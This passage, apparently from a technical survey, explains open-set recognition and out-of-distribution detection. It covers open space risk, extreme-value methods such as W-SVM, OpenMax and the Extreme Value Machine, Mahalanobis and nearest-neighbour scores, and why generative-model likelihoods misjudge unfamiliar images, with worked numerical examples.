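A threshold on softmax probabilities does not give the same guarantee. Bendale and Boult discuss a classifier that compares an input with the average of each class and applies softmax to minus half of each distance. If the distances to two class averages are 1 and 2, the nearer class gets a probability of 0.62. If they are 100 and 110, it gets 0.99. Both scores are tiny before normalization in the second case, but the softmax probability depends only on their relative size.

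Scheirer, Jain and Boult built a two-stage classifier, the W-SVM, on their condition. First, a model of the class alone rejects any input whose estimated membership is below a low threshold, which Geng and colleagues give as 0.001. An SVM whose scores are calibrated with Weibull distributions, from extreme value statistics, then classifies the rest. According to Mendes Júnior and colleagues, it is the first stage that bounds the accepted region. The recommended threshold for the second stage is half the openness of the problem, or 0.26 in the face example, but Geng and colleagues object that openness is usually unknown outside an experiment.

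### Learning the classes it rejects

A system that only rejects unknown inputs will keep rejecting a new class no matter how often it appears. Bendale and Boult therefore defined a larger task, open-world recognition, in which the system also learns new classes. It labels inputs from known classes and flags unknown ones. A person, or ideally an automatic process, labels the flagged inputs, and the system adds the new classes without retraining from scratch. It must limit the open space risk of each class it adds. In *The Extreme Value Machine*, Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) treat choosing which flagged inputs to label as a separate task, because labeling takes human time.

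Bendale and Boult's algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier, represents each class by the average $\mu_i$ of its training examples, after a linear transformation $W$ that brings images of the same class closer together. Its score for class $i$ is proportional to

$$1 - \frac{1}{\tau} \lVert W^\top x - W^\top \mu_i \rVert$$

The score is highest at the class average and reaches zero at distance $\tau$. The system labels an input unknown if it is farther than $\tau$ from every class average. To add a class, the system computes and stores the average of the class's newly labeled images, which takes very little time and leaves the transformation unchanged. Bendale and Boult chose $\tau$ by holding out some training classes and treating them as unknown.

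They tested the algorithm on ImageNet, with 500 classes that the system could learn and 500 that stayed unknown. It learned $W$ from 200 classes and then added the other 300 in steps of 100. At the end, with all 1,000 classes in the test, it improved on the ordinary nearest-average classifier by almost 74%. That classifier is a weak baseline because it cannot answer "unknown" and so gets every image from an unknown class wrong. The 1-vs-set machine, which cannot add new classes, did slightly better than Nearest Non-Outlier when both were trained on 50 classes. The experiment also assumed perfect labels at every step, so detection errors never affected what the system learned next. Rudd and colleagues criticize the algorithm for using only distances to class averages and ignoring how each class's examples are distributed. Because $\tau$ is the same for all classes, a class with varied examples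 gets no extra room.

### Unknowns inside the boundary

The main objection to this approach is that bounding the accepted region only prevents the classifier from accepting inputs far from the training data. It does nothing about unknown classes whose features fall inside the region. The disc in the example above has an open space risk of zero, and the risk would still be zero if every photograph of a wolf landed at the disc's center, because the formula does not include where unknown inputs fall. Scheirer and colleagues left this out deliberately, since including it would have required assumptions about classes that nobody has seen.

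Volume is also a poor substitute for that information when there are many features. In one of their experiments, each image had 3,780 features. With that many dimensions, a ball only 1% wider than another has more than 20 quadrillion times its volume, so the outermost part of the space dominates the calculation. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that many open-set algorithms provably bound the risk from unknown classes, but conclude that current techniques are insufficient for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks. The paper's authors include Boult and Scheirer, two of the theory's originators.

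The reply to this objection is that the guarantee covers only regions far from the training data. Open space is defined as the region where those data give no basis for a label. They do give one near the training examples of dogs, so if a wolf appears there, the problem is that the features fail to distinguish it from a dog.

This defends the theorem, but it means that the feature space must place unknown classes at a distance from known ones, which is harder when information has been discarded. If a classifier with two features ignores the second, a bounded interval on the first corresponds to an unbounded strip in the original plane, and inputs that differ only in the second feature receive the same score, however large the difference. Bendale and Boult warn that when a linear transformation drops dimensions, a small risk in the reduced space may correspond to a risk in the original space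 that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions dropped. Bendale and Boult (2016) later extended the guarantee to deep networks with OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax layer that uses the network's features. But if a network trained on cats and dogs gives a wolf the same features as a dog, no boundary in that feature space can separate them.

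## Setting the boundary with extreme value theory

If class membership falls with distance, a classifier still needs a limit beyond which an input no longer belongs to the class. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large and small values, offers a way to derive that limit from the training data. The W-SVM, OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine are three well-known open-set methods that use it.

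### Why the tail matters

If a detector rejects any input that lies too far from the average of a class, its threshold has to suit the tail of the distribution of distances, where the most extreme values are. The typical distance of the training examples is a poor guide. Suppose all the examples in one class lie about 1 unit from the class average, while in another class nine in ten lie at 0.5 and one in ten at 5.5. The mean distance is 1 in both, but a threshold of 2 accepts every example of the first class and rejects a tenth of the second.

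Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, note that the threshold usually lies where the extreme scores of members and non-members of a class overlap. Data are scarce in that region. With 1,000 training examples, a threshold that accepts 99% of them depends on the ten most distant ones. A threshold meant to accept 99.99% of future examples probably lies beyond all 1,000, so setting it requires a formula for the tail of the distribution.

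### The theorem and its three families

The Fisher-Tippett theorem narrows down the possible formulas. Imagine drawing $n$ values independently from one distribution, keeping only the largest, and repeating this many times. The maxima have a distribution of their own, which changes as $n$ grows. According to the theorem, if shifting and rescaling the maxima makes their distribution settle into a stable shape, that shape belongs to one of three families. Rudd and colleagues compare this to the central limit theorem, which gives the normal distribution a similar role for averages. After shifting and rescaling, one formula covers all three families:

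$$G(z) = \exp\left[-(1 + \xi z)^{-1/\xi}\right]$$

| Family | $\xi$ | Typical source of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | Positive | Distributions with heavy tails, such as incomes |
| Gumbel | Zero (as a limit) | Distributions with light tails, such as the normal |
| Reversed Weibull | Negative | Distributions with an upper limit, such as random numbers between 0 and 1 |

Weibull models arise here because distances cannot be negative. Negating a set of distances turns the smallest into the largest, and the negated values can never exceed zero. Of the extreme value families, only the reversed Weibull has an upper limit, so Rudd and colleagues conclude that the smallest distances follow its mirror image, the ordinary Weibull distribution. However, if values near the limit are extremely rare, the maxima can converge to the Gumbel family instead. The argument does not apply to the largest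 distances, because a lower limit of zero does not constrain the upper tail.

The main theorem of extreme value theory describes a limit for maxima. Not every distribution has such a limit, and a real training set may be far from it. Jang and Kim overstate the theorem when they write that the tails of any score distribution must follow an extreme value distribution.

An alternative is to model every value above some high threshold $u$. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, give the corresponding theorem. Under the same conditions, the amounts $y$ by which values exceed $u$ approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

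$$H(y) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale. This version suits a single training set because it uses all the extreme values in one sample instead of the maxima of many samples.

Oza and Patel (2019), in *C2AE*, used it to choose a threshold. Their network compresses an image and then reconstructs it with the help of a class label. It learns to reconstruct well when the label is right and badly when it is wrong. Oza and Patel fit one generalized Pareto distribution to the largest errors with right labels and another to the smallest errors with wrong labels. They then pick the threshold $t$ that minimizes

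$$(1 - p_u)\,P(\text{right-label error} > t) + p_u\,P(\text{wrong-label error} < t)$$

where $p_u$ is the assumed share of unknown inputs. If an image's error is above $t$ with every label, the system rejects it. Familiar images with wrong labels thus stand in for unknown classes during training.

### One threshold worked through

A Weibull distribution has a location $m$, a scale $s$ and a shape $\kappa$. The probability of a value no greater than $x$ is

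$$F(x) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{x - m}{s}\right)^{\kappa}}$$

Solving for $x$ gives the boundary that contains a chosen probability $p$:

$$x = m + s\,\left(-\ln(1 - p)\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

With location 0, scale 1, shape 2 and a probability of 0.99, the boundary is $\sqrt{4.605}$, or about 2.15. Doubling the scale doubles the boundary. At scale 1, a shape of 1 gives a longer tail and raises the boundary to 4.61, while a shape of 4 lowers it to 1.46.

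The boundary also depends on the tail size, the number of extreme values in the fit. Suppose the six largest training distances in a class are 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0. If the location stays at 0 and the shape at 2, the best-fitting scale is the square root of the average squared distance. Fitting all six distances gives a scale of 1.54 and a boundary of 3.30, while fitting only the two largest gives a scale of 1.90 and a boundary of 4.08. A larger tail can therefore tighten the boundary by including less extreme distances, though a full fit would also estimate the shape.

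The 0.99 applies only to the part of the class used in the fit. If the fit covers the 20 largest of 1,000 distances, or 2% of the class, a boundary that excludes 1% of that tail rejects about one familiar input in 5,000.

### The W-SVM

The W-SVM of Scheirer and colleagues uses Weibull curves to convert SVM scores into probabilities. The usual method, Platt calibration, fits an S-shaped curve that keeps rising with the score. Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017), in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*, explain that a threshold on this curve still accepts an unbounded region. For each known class, the W-SVM works as follows:

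1. The first stage, a one-class SVM, rules the class out if the input is very unlikely to belong to it.
2. A second SVM, trained to separate the class from the other known classes, gives the input a score.
3. A Weibull curve, fit to the members' scores nearest the decision boundary, converts this score into a probability of inclusion.
4. A reversed Weibull curve, fit to the non-members' scores nearest the boundary, gives the probability that the input is not one of the other known classes.
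5. The system multiplies the two probabilities.

The classifier chooses the class with the highest product, unless that product is below the second-stage threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.26, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 pass because their product is 0.56, but 0.5 and 0.4 fail because their product is 0.20.

Cruz and colleagues tested the W-SVM on KDDCUP'99, a dataset of network connections in which some types of attack appear only in the test data. When rejecting unknown attacks earned no credit, the W-SVM classified 90.1% of the connections correctly, compared with 91.1% for an SVM with Platt calibration. The W-SVM scored higher once accuracy on unknown attacks counted for 7% of the total. Cruz and colleagues stress that the dataset is too old to show how either system would perform on a modern network.

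Geng and colleagues object that the W-SVM uses the same thresholds for every class, although some classes are more spread out than others. Another weakness is that the probability in step 4 depends on which other classes are known. If an input from an unknown class resembles none of them, step 4 counts toward accepting it, and only the one-class SVM and the probability of inclusion can then reject it.

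### OpenMax

OpenMax applied extreme value theory to deep networks. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, observed that an image normally produces a pattern of logits across related classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, also raises the scores of other sharks and large fish. An image from an unknown class may get a high "hammerhead" score without the usual scores for those related classes. OpenMax therefore measures how unusual an image's pattern of logits is.

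Preparing the system takes three steps after ordinary training:

1. Collect the logits of every training image that the network classifies correctly.
2. Average them within each class to get the class's typical pattern.
3. Measure how far each of these images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.

For a new input, the system computes the distance to the averages of the highest-scoring classes. If $d_i$ is the distance for the class in rank $i$, and $F_i$ is that class's Weibull distribution, $F_i(d_i)$ estimates the probability that the input is an outlier. OpenMax multiplies the class's logit by

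$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} F_i(d_i)$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of top classes it considers, 10 in their experiments. (The printed algorithm has $1 - F_i$ in place of $F_i$, which would penalize the most typical inputs, but the text describes the version given here.) The amount removed from all the logits becomes the logit of a new class, "unknown", and softmax then runs over the enlarged list. The system rejects the input if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is too low.

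The table follows an airplane image through a classifier for dogs, cats and horses, with invented values and $\alpha = 3$.

| Class | Logit | Outlier probability | Revised logit | Softmax probability | OpenMax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6.0 | 0.90 | 2.40 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Cat | 3.0 | 0.99 | 2.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Horse | 1.0 | No effect at rank 3 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Unknown | None | None | 4.59 | None | 0.82 |

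The dog logit falls by 3.60 and the cat logit by 0.99, and the sum of these reductions, 4.59, becomes the logit for "unknown". A real dog with the same logits but an outlier probability of 0.05 for "dog" would still have a dog probability of 0.96.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet, an early deep network trained to recognize 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test had 50,000 images from those classes, 15,000 from other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are unrecognizable to people but receive high scores. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a threshold on softmax probabilities did. Larger tails helped it reject unknown and fooling images, but beyond a tail size of 20 it also rejected too many images from known classes.

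Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax will probably miss an unknown class that differs only slightly from a known one, such as another species of shark. Geng and colleagues add that ordinary training does not reward a network for placing images near their class average, so distance from that average may be a poor measure of class membership. The theory also supports OpenMax less well than it supports the Extreme Value Machine. OpenMax fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances, but the fact that distances cannot fall below zero justifies that distribution only for the smallest. Bendale and Boult also recommend choosing the settings using some images from unknown classes, so the result depends on how closely those images resemble the unknowns that the system later receives.

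### The Extreme Value Machine

The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) of Rudd and colleagues draws a boundary around individual training examples. It estimates how far each example's class could extend before meeting another class:

1. For a training example $x_i$, compute half the distance to every example of the other classes. If $x_i$ and one of those examples were the nearest pair, the boundary would lie halfway between them.
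2. Fit a Weibull distribution to the smallest of these half-distances.
3. Use the fitted scale $s_i$ and shape $\kappa_i$ to give any new input $x$ a probability of inclusion:

$$\Psi_i(x) = e^{-\left(\frac{\lVert x_i - x \rVert}{s_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}}$$

4. Take the highest such probability in each class as the class's score. (Averaging the few highest worked slightly better.)
5. Assign the input to the class with the highest score, or reject it if that score is below a threshold.

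With a scale of 2 and a shape of 4, the probability is 0.94 at a distance of 1, 0.37 at a distance of 2, and 0.006 at a distance of 3. Here a larger tail tends to push the boundary outward because it includes more distant examples of other classes. In OpenMax, a larger tail tends to have the opposite effect.

Storing a curve for every example would take a lot of memory, so the EVM keeps only representative examples, called extreme vectors. An example is redundant if the curve of another example in its class assigns it a probability of at least 0.5. Finding the smallest set that covers the whole class is a version of the set cover problem, which is too hard to solve exactly at scale, so the EVM approximates it by repeatedly choosing the example that covers the most others. On ImageNet, it kept between 25% and 29% of the training examples.

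Rudd and colleagues first tested the EVM on letters of the alphabet, with 15 letters known and up to 11 unknown. The EVM did about as well as the W-SVM while storing far fewer examples. On ImageNet, it clearly outperformed Nearest Non-Outlier, an earlier algorithm that represents each class by a single average.

The tail size is harder to justify. Rudd and colleagues admit that the theory offers no principled way to choose the tail size, which accounts for most of the variation in the EVM's performance. They selected it by treating some known classes as unknown. This gave a tail size of 75 for the letters, or 0.5% of the training set, but 33,998 for ImageNet, about half of the first batch of training data. They argue that both tails amount to about 0.17 examples per feature per class, but for the letters that figure is roughly right only if all 26 count as classes. With the 15 classes that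 the system learned, it is 0.31. In any case, extreme value theory gives little support to a model fitted to half the data, because the theory describes only extremes.

### What known classes reveal about unknown ones

Vignotto and Engelke mainly criticize the EVM for accepting inputs farther from a class when the other known classes are far away. Suppose the nearest other class to the dogs is 20 units away, and the fitted scale is 10. With a shape of 4, the EVM gives an input 5 units from the nearest dog a 0.94 probability of inclusion, even if every training dog lies within 1 unit of another. If a class of cats were only 4 units from the dogs, the scale would be about 2 and the same input would get a probability of practically zero. The distance between dogs and cats therefore affects whether the EVM accepts an input that may be neither, even though the positions of known classes may not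 indicate where unknown ones will lie.

They demonstrated this with three known classes and one unknown class, all simulated from two-dimensional normal distributions. The unknown class was well separated from the known ones, but its distance to the nearest was small compared with the distances among the known classes. The EVM's AUROC was 0.853, while two alternatives that ignore the distances between known classes reached 0.997 and 0.999.

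The simpler alternative, the GEV classifier, measures the distance from each training example to its nearest neighbor and fits an extreme value distribution to these distances. It rejects an input whose nearest neighbor is unusually far away under that distribution. A developer can set the false-alarm rate directly, for example at 5%, whereas Vignotto and Engelke found no way to do so with the EVM's threshold. The other alternative uses the generalized Pareto distribution.

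Vignotto and Engelke also dispute the EVM's derivation. A Weibull distribution with its location at zero implies that examples of different classes can be arbitrarily close together, which is false if a gap separates the classes. They add that fitting the smallest distances in a single sample requires the generalized Pareto theorem, not the Fisher-Tippett theorem. They also warn against choosing settings by treating some known classes as unknown, since this again assumes that real unknowns will resemble those classes.

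The simulation shows that the EVM can fail on an easy problem, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real data. On the letters, the generalized Pareto classifier performed best and the EVM was competitive. The alternatives control false alarms, but they too can miss unknown classes that lie near the training data. The criticism applies less directly to OpenMax, which fits a distribution to the distances between each class's examples and the class average, so being far from other classes doesn't widen a class's boundary.

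### Better classifiers and recent comparisons

The case for specialized methods weakened when Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) improved the baseline in *Open-Set Recognition*. They found that a network's accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with its AUROC for unknown ones across standard small benchmarks. They trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied versions of the training images and other standard improvements, and used its largest logit as the score. This raised the baseline's AUROC by 0.156 on average, and from 0.577 to 0.830 on TinyImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs. The improved baseline beat the leading specialized methods of the time on four of six benchmarks. When one of those methods received the same training improvements, its average AUROC was almost identical to the baseline's.

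The correlation was weaker across different types of network on ImageNet, at 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Similar classes were harder to reject, lowering AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.006. This small effect raises doubts about the W-SVM's recommended threshold, which depends on openness.

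Some of the originators of extreme-value methods now share this view. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), including Boult, who co-authored both OpenMax and the EVM, write that the two methods did not do much better than a good ordinary classifier. They suggest that this is because the methods did not use the weights of the network's final layer, which determine how much each feature counts toward each class. This explanation fits the EVM better than the original OpenMax, which measures distances between logits that already reflect those weights.

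Benchmark results for OpenMax are consistent with that assessment. *RankOOD* (2025) compares it with the plain softmax score on near-OOD inputs. OpenMax had the lower AUROC on all three familiar datasets, with 0.876 against 0.880 for CIFAR-10, 0.764 against 0.803 for CIFAR-100, and 0.803 against 0.833 for a 200-class selection from ImageNet. Its FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 was better, however, at 44% against 48%. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports the same CIFAR-100 averages and error margins, so the two papers evidently use the same runs and are not independent evidence.

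OpenMax can still help in other settings. In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), an electronic nose was used to recognize plant diseases by the gases they produce. OpenMax was far better than softmax at rejecting unfamiliar diseases and was among the best methods tested, but the experiment withheld only five pathogens, too few to rank the methods. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026), on identifying radio devices by their signals, notes that a badly chosen tail size noticeably worsens OpenMax's results.

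Extreme value theory is still used. Boult's group applied Weibull models to an agent's prediction errors in CartPole3D. Rabinowitz and colleagues name PostMax as the previous state of the art for large-scale open-set image recognition. PostMax divides the largest logit by the magnitude of the feature vector, then uses an extreme value distribution to turn the result into a probability. Their method, COSTARR, which does not use an extreme value model, outperformed PostMax on ImageNet. It multiplies the normalized largest logit by a measure of how closely the input's features, before and after weighting, match the average for the predicted class.

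## Distance and density as measures of unfamiliarity

OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine fit curves to distances before deciding whether to reject an input. A detector can also use a distance directly as its novelty score, or it can estimate the density of familiar inputs around a new one. Both approaches can fail badly when seemingly minor choices, such as how to scale the features, are wrong.

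### Distance to the nearest class

Mahalanobis distance, a long-established measure in statistics, compares each deviation from an average with the usual amount of variation in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the features of an already trained classifier:

1. Average the features of the training images in each class $c$ to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
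2. Subtract each image's class mean from its features and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the remainders. This matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. All classes share it.
3. For a new input with features $f(x)$, compute the squared distance to every class mean and use the smallest as the novelty score:

$$S(x) = \min_c \,(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

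Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 4 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the mean, but the first has an unremarkable squared score of 4²/16 = 1, while the second has a squared score of 4²/1 = 16. Correlation also affects the score. If both features instead have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the squared score is 1.1 for (1, 1) and 10 for (1, −1), because the features of familiar inputs usually rise and fall together.

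The score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, with the same covariance in every class. Lee and colleagues point out that class probabilities then take exactly the form of a softmax. This is weak support for the assumption, since other feature distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. But they also found that assigning each image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer.

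Lee and colleagues tested the score with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, as the OOD data. The AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the softmax score, and FPR@95 fell from 68% to 45%. Two additions helped more than the change of score. One alters each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which in practice separates familiar from OOD images more clearly. The other combines distances from several layers of the network. With both, the AUROC reached 0.991 and FPR@95 fell to 4%. A small classifier trained on validation samples sets the weight of each layer, so the validation set needs examples to represent unfamiliar inputs. However, Lee and colleagues report that they could tune the method on familiar data alone without losing performance.

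### Distance to the nearest examples

If the features of a class formed a ring, their mean would lie in the empty middle. An input with features at that mean would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though no training example is near it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that doesn't assume any particular shape. It stores the features of the training images and uses the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbor as the novelty score, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1{,}000$ for ImageNet.

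This distance is also a rough measure of density. If the $k$-th nearest of $n$ training examples is at distance $r$, the density near the input is about $k/(nV)$, where $V$ is the volume within distance $r$ of the input, so a large $r$ means a sparse region. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on $r$ gives the best possible decision for the estimated densities, assuming OOD inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense region of familiar features. Like open space risk, the proof therefore doesn't cover new classes whose features fall among the familiar ones.

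On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbor score had an average FPR@95 of 29% over five OOD datasets, against 38% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers, missing 9% of them against 28% for nearest neighbors, but much worse on a set of scene photographs, missing 84% against 48%. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance missed 87% of OOD images on average, compared with 67% for the softmax score and 55% for nearest neighbors. The nearest-neighbor score worked almost as well there when it stored features for a random 1% of the more than one million images instead of all of them.

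### What normalization changes

Sun and colleagues also divided every feature vector by its length, so that only its direction mattered. For an ImageNet network trained to bring images of the same class together, this lowered FPR@95 by 61 percentage points. Without this step, distance depends heavily on length. Two vectors at a 30-degree angle are 5.2 units apart if both have length 10, but 0.52 units apart if both have length 1. Familiar images tended to have longer vectors than OOD images, so the vectors of two familiar images could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

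The comparison on ordinary classifiers therefore mixed two changes, because only the nearest-neighbor score used normalized features. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) also normalized the features for Mahalanobis distance, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring new inputs. They first checked the Gaussian assumption by drawing random vectors from the fitted distributions. These vectors varied little in length, since fluctuations in a thousand or so features largely average out. In several networks, however, the real feature vectors varied far more in length, both within and between classes. Inputs with longer vectors then got higher novelty scores, whether or not they were familiar.

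Over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, normalization reduced the average FPR@95 of Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9%. On this larger set of mostly newer networks, the nearest-neighbor score averaged 48.9%, worse than even the unnormalized Mahalanobis distance. Some of the OOD datasets contain stray images of familiar classes. On NINCO, whose creators removed such images, normalization reduced the FPR@95 of Mahalanobis distance by more, 10.9 points.

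Normalization did not help three of the 44 networks, two of which already had feature lengths that behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts. Normalization also corrected a weakness on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, such as noise or a single color, which often produce short feature vectors. For three networks, unnormalized Mahalanobis distance missed at least 10% of the images in 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds, respectively. After normalization, it missed less than 10% of the images in every kind for all three.

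In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) conclude that Mahalanobis distance failed on ImageNet because of the geometry of the raw features, not because the principle was wrong. In their benchmark, scores based on class averages or decision boundaries did better when training had clustered each class tightly around its average. From measurements of this geometry, they could predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network without any OOD data. This makes the choice of distance less arbitrary, but the features still limit detection. Li and colleagues found that even a classifier trained on labeled OOD features could not fully separate difficult OOD images from familiar ones.

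### Likelihood and the house numbers

A generative model learns the distribution of inputs without using labels or a classifier's features, and many such models can compute a likelihood for any new input. For images, this likelihood is a probability density, meaning probability per unit of volume in the space of possible images. The obvious detector flags inputs with low likelihood, an idea that dates to at least 1994.

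Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow, a model that converts images into Gaussian noise by reversible steps and can therefore compute an image's density exactly. They trained it on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihood of images of house numbers from SVHN. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's density, divided by the number of values in the image (3,072 here), so lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

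| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.46 |
| House numbers | 2.39 |
| A single uniform color | 0.59 |

The model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs it had trained on. The gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test images was 1.07 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image, so the density was typically higher for house numbers by a factor of around $2^{3300}$. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images could not explain the gap. A model trained on clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST similarly gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing (1.83 bits per dimension for digits against 2.96 for clothing, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood).

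The result also held for two other kinds of generative model: PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

In a similar experiment, *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.095, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.905, but would not work in general. It would fail for a Glow model trained on house numbers, which does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

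Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to SVHN "sitting inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixels have roughly the same average values but vary less. Suppose a model has learned a Gaussian with a variance of 4 in each dimension. The log density of a value then falls by its squared distance from the mean divided by 8. This penalty averages 0.5 per dimension for data drawn from this Gaussian, but only 0.125 for data with the same mean and a variance of 1. Over 3,072 dimensions, the narrower data gain an average of 1,152 units of log density, even if they resemble the training data only in their mean. The full analysis is an approximation for a restricted version of Glow, but it correctly predicted that shifting images toward gray, which reduces their variance, would raise their likelihood.

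### High density, few samples

A model can assign its highest density to inputs that it almost never produces. Consider a Gaussian in 100 dimensions, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each. The density at distance $r$ from the center is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it is highest at the center and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times lower at a distance of 10. Yet almost every random sample lies about 10 units from the center, and about 95% lie between 8.6 and 11.4. This is because a sample's squared distance is the sum of 100 squared values that each average 1, so it averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14.

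This happens because volume grows rapidly with radius in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a thin shell with radius 10 has $2^{99}$ times the volume of an equally thin shell with radius 5. The Gaussian's density is lower in the outer shell by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{16}$, but the extra volume outweighs this, so the outer shell contains about 33 trillion times as many samples. A detector that flags the 5% of samples with the lowest density would draw its boundary about 11.2 from the center. It would accept the center as the most familiar input possible, although the Gaussian would almost never produce a sample there.

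Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the house numbers are a case of the same phenomenon. The CIFAR-10 model never generated anything that looked like a house number, despite giving house numbers the higher density. They therefore suggested checking whether inputs are typical. A batch of $M$ inputs is typical if its average negative log density is close to the value expected for the model's own samples, the entropy $H$:

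$$\left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right| \leq \epsilon$$

For one sample from the Gaussian above, the left side simplifies to $\frac{1}{2}\lvert 100 - r^2 \rvert$. With $\epsilon = 20$, inputs between 7.7 and 11.8 units from the center count as typical. The center gives 50, so the test flags it. Mahalanobis distance has no such lower limit, so an input exactly at a class mean gets the lowest possible novelty score, however few familiar inputs lie there.

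### Testing for typicality

To apply the definition, Nalisnick and colleagues estimate $H$ as the average negative log density of the training images. They then draw many random batches of held-out familiar images, compute how far each batch deviates from $H$, and set $\epsilon$ so that 99% of the batches pass. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and 100% of ten-image batches. It wrongly flagged about 1% of familiar batches.

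The method requires batches in which all the inputs come from the same source, and the test assumes that those inputs are independent. An agent can easily collect a batch of recent observations, but successive observations are usually related, so a threshold calibrated on independent images could be wrong for them.

The test also works only if unfamiliar inputs have unusual likelihoods. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have different classes. When they trained Glow on photographs of celebrities' faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces. No batch size can help in that case, because the test uses only the average likelihood. The result also depended on the model.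 With Fashion-MNIST as the familiar data and pictures of letters as the OOD data, the test flagged every batch of 25 under Glow but only 1% under PixelCNN.

### Subtracting the background

Ren and colleagues blame the failure on parts of an input that reveal little about its class. In their clothing model, for example, likelihood was strongly correlated with the number of black background pixels (a correlation of 0.85), and handwritten digits have a lot of black background. Their remedy uses two generative models. The first trains on the familiar data. The second trains on copies in which random values have replaced some of the originals, typically 10% to 20%, to destroy the meaningful structure while leaving the general statistics of the background. The score is the difference between the two log likelihoods:

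$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where $\theta_0$ denotes the background model. Suppose a familiar image has a log likelihood of −700 under the first model and −730 under the background model, while an OOD image has −500 and −502. Plain likelihood favors the OOD image, but the ratio is 30 for the familiar image and only 2 for the other. A low ratio indicates novelty.

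In the house-number experiment, this raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931. Ren and colleagues also built a more realistic test from short sequences of bacterial DNA. The familiar sequences came from 10 classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the OOD sequences came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626, partly because it depended on the proportion of G and C bases in the DNA, which varies widely among bacteria. The ratio scored 0.755, the best of the methods they compared, while Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.525. Even the ratio would therefore rank a familiar sequence as more novel than an OOD one about a quarter of the time.

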